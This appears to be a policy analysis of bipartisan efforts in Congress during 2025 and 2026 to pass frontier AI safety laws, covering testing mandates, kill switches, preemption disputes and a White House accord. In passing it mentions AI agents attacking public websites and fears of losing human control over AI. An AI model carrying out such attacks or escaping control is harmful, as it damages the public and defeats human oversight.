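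## Attempts to pass a bipartisan frontier AI safety law, 2025–2026

Voters in both parties favored mandatory safety testing of AI models in 2026, but members of Congress who tried to require it had to choose an agency, set penalties and decide what would happen to state laws. Several bipartisan pairs and small groups agreed on a text. The group that included the majority leader and had the most control over the Senate's schedule never published one. Congress had passed none of the proposals by early December, and any bill that is not law by January 3, 2027 will expire with the outgoing Congress.

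### The Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced their bill in September 2025. It would create a program at the Department of Energy to test advanced AI systems and evaluate the risk of serious incidents, including loss of control. Developers would have to take part and give the department the information it needed. A company that released a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

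A year later, Hawley presented the bill as an extension of what Trump's officials were already doing. Roll Call reported that he told reporters he welcomed the administration's doing some testing informally and wanted "a little more process around it". This was a shrewd way to recruit Republicans, since they could vote for the program without criticizing the president.

In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote, arguing that AI agents' attacks on public websites had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do. Solender pointed out that Congress now tends to cooperate across party lines mainly in crises. After the pandemic and the January 6 attack on the Capitol, it passed a $1.2 trillion infrastructure law, a $280 billion law on semiconductors and research, and the first major gun safety law in decades. The alarm in September was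 weaker than in those crises because most of the feared harm had not happened yet. The House was also about to leave for a six-week recess. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on Hawley's bill or on two other Senate proposals.

Mandatory testing did attract another Republican, Senator Marsha Blackburn. A draft bill from her office includes an "advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program" with mandatory participation and penalties. But the program is part of a long package that also covers children's online safety and AI companions, so a senator who wanted only the testing program would have to accept or renegotiate everything else.

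### The Cruz-Klobuchar-Thune talks

Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were meanwhile negotiating a different bill. This centrist, bipartisan effort had an advantage over Hawley's because Thune, as majority leader, could bring a bill to the Senate floor, and Cruz chaired the committee that would consider it first. Thune and Klobuchar had also worked together in the previous Congress to win committee approval for a bill on AI innovation and accountability.

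The talks were not urgent at first. Cruz canceled a markup, the meeting where a committee amends and votes on a bill, before the August recess because he wanted to focus on child safety. In early September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that people building AI believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Several other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke out.

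In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) reported on September 10 that the senators might introduce their bill within a week. Her sources thought no other bill had a chance before 2027. AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on a draft. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, urged Congress to choose "meaningful action over policy perfection".

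The draft would have created a duty of care, legally requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the senators were debating whether the secretary of commerce could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would have overridden state AI laws. Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks described these terms. The senators had published no text, so details could have changed from week to week.

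Within a day of the optimistic report, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, predicted difficulties. The senators had at least four issues to settle.

The hardest question was apparently who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar said that any agreement had to make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Republicans generally wanted industry to have a large role. Thom Tillis, for example, rejected Trump's claim that the danger was a hoax but still thought companies should first work out how to regulate themselves, after which Congress "could codify some of" their rules. The choice of tester matters a great deal under a duty of care, because a developer that tests its own model also chooses the evidence the secretary of commerce must use to judge whether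 it took reasonable steps.

The senators also had to decide which dangers to cover. Cruz described the bill as addressing catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", while Klobuchar spoke more broadly of guardrails for AI risks. Cruz's description did not mention the hacking by AI agents that had alarmed Congress that summer, or the loss of human control that the departing researchers feared. Republicans could more easily defend a narrower bill as a national security measure, but it would have done less about the events that had made it urgent.

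Negotiators were also still discussing how much power the government should have to block a model. The last dispute was over preempting state laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the negotiations. She opposed a light-touch approach, wanted independent testing, and would not accept preemption in exchange for a weak federal standard. Klobuchar could make a deal with Cruz, but she could not deliver the votes of Cantwell or of Democrats who shared Cantwell's objections. Cantwell's position will matter more in January, when she is in line to chair the committee.

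The talks had stalled by September 29, and the bill had no date. Nineteen days earlier, it had seemed that the bill might appear within a week. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz and Klobuchar had both confirmed the committee would not act before the election. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz said, adding that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session.

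The disagreements had surfaced three days before Trump wrote, on September 14, that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and Thune and Cruz kept negotiating after his post. His opposition probably did more to lower the bill's priority than to disrupt the talks. The day after the post, Thune wondered whether the bill would get any traction "with everything going on right now". His deputy, John Barrasso, saw no solution that was heading for a vote, and several senators said that Republicans had barely discussed AI regulation at their weekly policy lunch.

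Even a successful agreement would have had critics on the left. Bernie Sanders was preparing a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat in the House, wanted government certification of new models, a new federal agency, and criminal penalties for companies. Soon after the talks stalled, Democrats put forward their own proposals instead of waiting for Cruz. Cantwell unveiled a framework for catastrophic AI risks, and on the same day a House Democrat floated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

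### Kill switches and early access to models

Some senators tried to avoid these disputes with shorter bills. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to seek unanimous consent on September 16 for a bill requiring a "kill switch" in AI systems. According to Everett and Gold, he thought a broader bill would be impossible before the midterms and probably also in the lame-duck session.

In the House, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, also proposed a kill switch. Their bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down, while Kennedy's would leave control of the switch to companies. Pollsters who found broad support for an off switch had not asked voters whether companies or the government should control it. Members who support a switch can still disagree about whether the greater danger is a company refusing to shut down a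 model that earns it billions of dollars or an official shutting one down for political reasons.

Other proposals would give the government access to models before release. Mark Warner introduced a bill in July 2026 to create an AI Risk Board and require developers to give the National Security Agency their models at least 21 days before releasing them. Companies that failed to comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) lists no cosponsors from either party.

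Cruz blocked another bill, which would have created an AI Safety Board with access to models for 45 days before release. That is more than twice Warner's minimum, and a six-week wait would be expensive in an industry that releases new models every few months. As a committee chairman in the middle of his own negotiations over AI, Cruz also had reason to object to a bill that bypassed him, so his objection is weak evidence that he would refuse all testing before release.

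Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, told Grube (2026), in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*, that he wanted Congress to set safety rules before something "horrifying" happened. The surveillance debate gives some support for acting early. The compromise that the House Judiciary Committee reached after September 11 did not last, and a law written after an AI disaster might not be the one safety advocates want.

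### The White House Accord

On September 29, the day news broke that the Senate talks had stalled, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, not only systems that surpass humans. On December 3 the White House announced the accord's first deadlines (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

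The accord could easily become a substitute for a law. House Speaker Mike Johnson had already argued that AI companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", and he and his members can now point to auditors as proof. Members who voted against the Amash amendment in 2013 could similarly point to Pompeo's milder amendment. The accord also costs its signers less than a law would, because a voluntary commitment carries no fine. Two weeks before the signing, the left and right groups whose letter ARI published had warned the Senate that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

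It could also make a law easier to pass, much as Tillis suggested. Companies that have already hired auditors gain little by opposing a requirement to hire them. The auditors will learn which documents they need and which questions companies avoid. If the January standards appear on time, legislators will have, four weeks after the new Congress meets, a text that a Republican White House and six large companies have accepted. Chip policy followed a similar path when Jim Banks proposed writing an administration export rule into statute.

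An auditor whom the company chooses, pays and can dismiss may learn a great deal without telling the public any of it. Congress could build on the accord most easily if its standards let auditors publish serious findings and specified the consequences of failing an audit. If the standards require only a safety team and a written policy, neither they nor a law that copied them would add much to what leading companies already do.

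In August, before the accord, a policy blueprint from the advocacy group ARI (2026) described administration officials as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Companies have reason to cooperate with a government that can delay their products this way, even if their commitments are called voluntary. A statute would give officials more formal power, but it could also limit them by requiring them to state a reason and letting the company go to court, as the Senate draft would have done. Some Republicans and companies may come to prefer such a statute once they imagine a Democratic president using the same unwritten power.

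### Anthropic's draft bill

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each published ideas for federal legislation by August, so the leading developers were open to some form of law. Anthropic went further and confidentially circulated a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on October 16. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, even though Anthropic had favored stronger safeguards than most of its rivals and had refused some of the Pentagon's demands.

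The draft defined a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or $1 billion in damage, according to Kyrylenko's *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* (2026). California's existing law uses almost the same threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* gives examples of what that law covers, including new biological weapons, large attacks on power grids or financial systems, and AI systems acting harmfully at scale without meaningful human oversight.

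Advocates had more reason to worry about enforcement under Anthropic's draft. The outside evaluators who checked a company's models would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If an evaluator found that a model already on sale could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, the secretary of commerce could order a provisional halt under the FRONTIER Act. Under Anthropic's draft, the model could stay on sale until a judge agreed to block it.

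Requiring a judge's approval makes it harder for an official to punish a company for its politics, a risk Anthropic had reason to take seriously after its dispute with the Pentagon. Judges can also issue emergency orders within hours. But the government would have to prove its case while the danger continued, and it might depend on the developer for most of its evidence.

The draft would also have overridden some state laws. After the criticism, Anthropic admitted that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The episode shows that a bill's wording can divide safety advocates from a company that largely shares their fears but has its own interests in how easily officials can stop its products and how many state laws it must follow.

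### The SAFE AI Act

In the House, Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan call for urgent AI rules on September 16 (Common Dreams, *"We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike"*, 2026). Two months later, he and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, joined Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, to outline the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act.

The plan from Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more openness from frontier AI companies. An outside party would check the companies' work. Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties, and the government would have emergency authority to stop models that posed a serious and immediate danger. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the plan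 "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws.

Republican leaders had wanted federal law to replace state AI laws, but Maloy praised the bill because it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". Republican governors made similar arguments for state authority when they fought the 2025 moratorium. Her support suggests that a federal minimum could attract Republicans from states that want to regulate AI themselves, although she is only one member.

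The sponsors released a full discussion draft on December 2, according to Beyer's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service. The old Congress had only a month left, so they were in practice writing for the next one. They had asked outside experts and the relevant committees for suggestions before settling the text. That gives people a chance to object while the sponsors can still make changes, but it also means the three sponsors have yet to face most opponents of their agreement.

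### What the state laws show

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Democrats controlled both legislative chambers and the governor's office in all three states, so supporters could pass the bills without Republican votes. Any Republican support required no concessions from Democrats.

The states are good evidence that legislators can settle definitions, deadlines and penalties for frontier models, but much weaker evidence that left and right can do so together. A frontier law from a state where each party controls one chamber, or one that Republicans passed on their own, would be far more informative about the prospects in Congress.

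The state record also shows obstacles other than party conflict. Democrats controlled both California and New York when Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047 and New York retreated on outside evaluation. Federal negotiators would probably have had some of their trouble with testing even if they had all belonged to one party.

### Where support breaks

The table compares the main federal proposals of 2025 and 2026. A dash means that descriptions of the proposal did not mention the point. For the FRONTIER Act, *Congress moves at tech pace* names three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, one more Democrat than LegiScan lists.

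| Proposal | Sponsors | Who enforces it | What officials could order | Effect on state laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | 1 R, 1 D | Department of Energy | Testing before release | No preemption clause | Introduced in 2025; sponsors sought a vote in September 2026 |
| Cruz-Klobuchar-Thune draft | 2 R, 1 D | Commerce Department, with details unsettled | Proof of reasonable precautions; a block on release | Overrides them | Talks stalled in September; no public text |
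| FRONTIER Act | 3 R, 3 D | Commerce Department | A halt or restrictions in an emergency | July bill overrides some; Trahan's November revision sets a minimum | July bill in committee |
| SAFE AI Act | 1 R, 2 D | – | A stop in an emergency | Sets a minimum | Discussion draft released December 2 |
| Lieu-Moran bill | 1 R, 1 D | Department of Homeland Security | A shutdown | – | No floor vote by mid-September |
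| Kennedy bill | 1 R | Companies control the switch | – | – | Sponsor planned to seek unanimous consent in September |
| Warner bill | 1 D | National Security Agency tests models | Access 21 days before release | – | Introduced in July |
| Blackburn draft | 1 R | – | Participation in testing | Overrides state AI laws in exchange for federal protections | Draft |
| Anthropic's draft | None (company proposal) | Government, through the courts | A block, if a court finds imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides some | Company promised revisions |

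Enforcement power was less of an obstacle than the case for partisan sorting would suggest. Republicans sponsored the FRONTIER Act, the Lieu-Moran bill and the SAFE AI Act, all of which would let the government stop a dangerous model. Thune and Cruz, who are much closer to their party's leadership than Hawley is, at least considered a similar power. These Republicans are a self-selected group, and many of their colleagues would balk at giving an agency that power. Still, the three bills show that conservative support for AI safety does not always end when a draft names a regulator.

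Disagreement over which agency should do the testing has split its supporters among several small bills. Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Department of Energy, Lieu and Moran chose Homeland Security, and Warner gave the main testing role to the NSA. Trahan wanted the Commerce Department because it would work "out in the open", rather than inside the national security agencies. Each choice has a reasonable argument behind it. The Energy Department has weapons laboratories, the NSA has expertise in hacking, and a civilian department is less worrying to people who remember the surveillance scandals. Different committees oversee these agencies, and they may want to keep control of the subject.

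Negotiators could probably settle the choice of department by putting one in charge and requiring it to use the others' experts. Lieu privately proposed creating a bipartisan select committee on AI if Democrats won the House, which could give members one place to compare the plans. After the Pulte dispute, agreeing on a person to run the program might be harder than agreeing on a department, especially under the FRONTIER Act, which would let one under secretary of commerce both write the rules and license the outside evaluators (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026).

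The dispute over state law is harder to resolve. The Senate draft would have overridden state laws, and Cantwell would accept that only with a strong federal standard. Trahan's revision and the SAFE AI Act would set only a minimum that states could exceed, an approach that tends to lose Republican and industry support. Maloy's support shows the division is not strictly partisan, but three of the proposals with Republican sponsors would override some state laws, and the party's Senate leaders backed one of them.

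A stronger federal law might settle this. Cantwell's objection was conditional, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act won over some critics of the June draft. But as a bill gives a federal agency more power, more Republicans may withdraw their support for other reasons. Nobody has yet shown that a bill can be strong enough for Cantwell and still acceptable to Cruz.

The White House was only one reason that legislation failed in 2026. Even if Trump had endorsed the Senate draft in September, the senators who wrote it would still have lacked an agreement on testing and state law, and they would still have needed Democratic votes to reach 60. Trump made passage harder by giving other Republicans little reason to help.

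His opposition will matter more in 2027. Democrats will set the schedule in both chambers, and if their 56 senators stay united, they will need four Republicans to end a filibuster. In 2026 Hawley, Cruz, Thune, Blackburn and Kennedy all worked on proposals that would have placed duties on AI companies, so four votes are possible if enough of those senators can accept the same text. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes if every senator voted, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans. A deal on state law might win the first four, but the other seven would have to defy the president, and none of these negotiations has tested whether they would.
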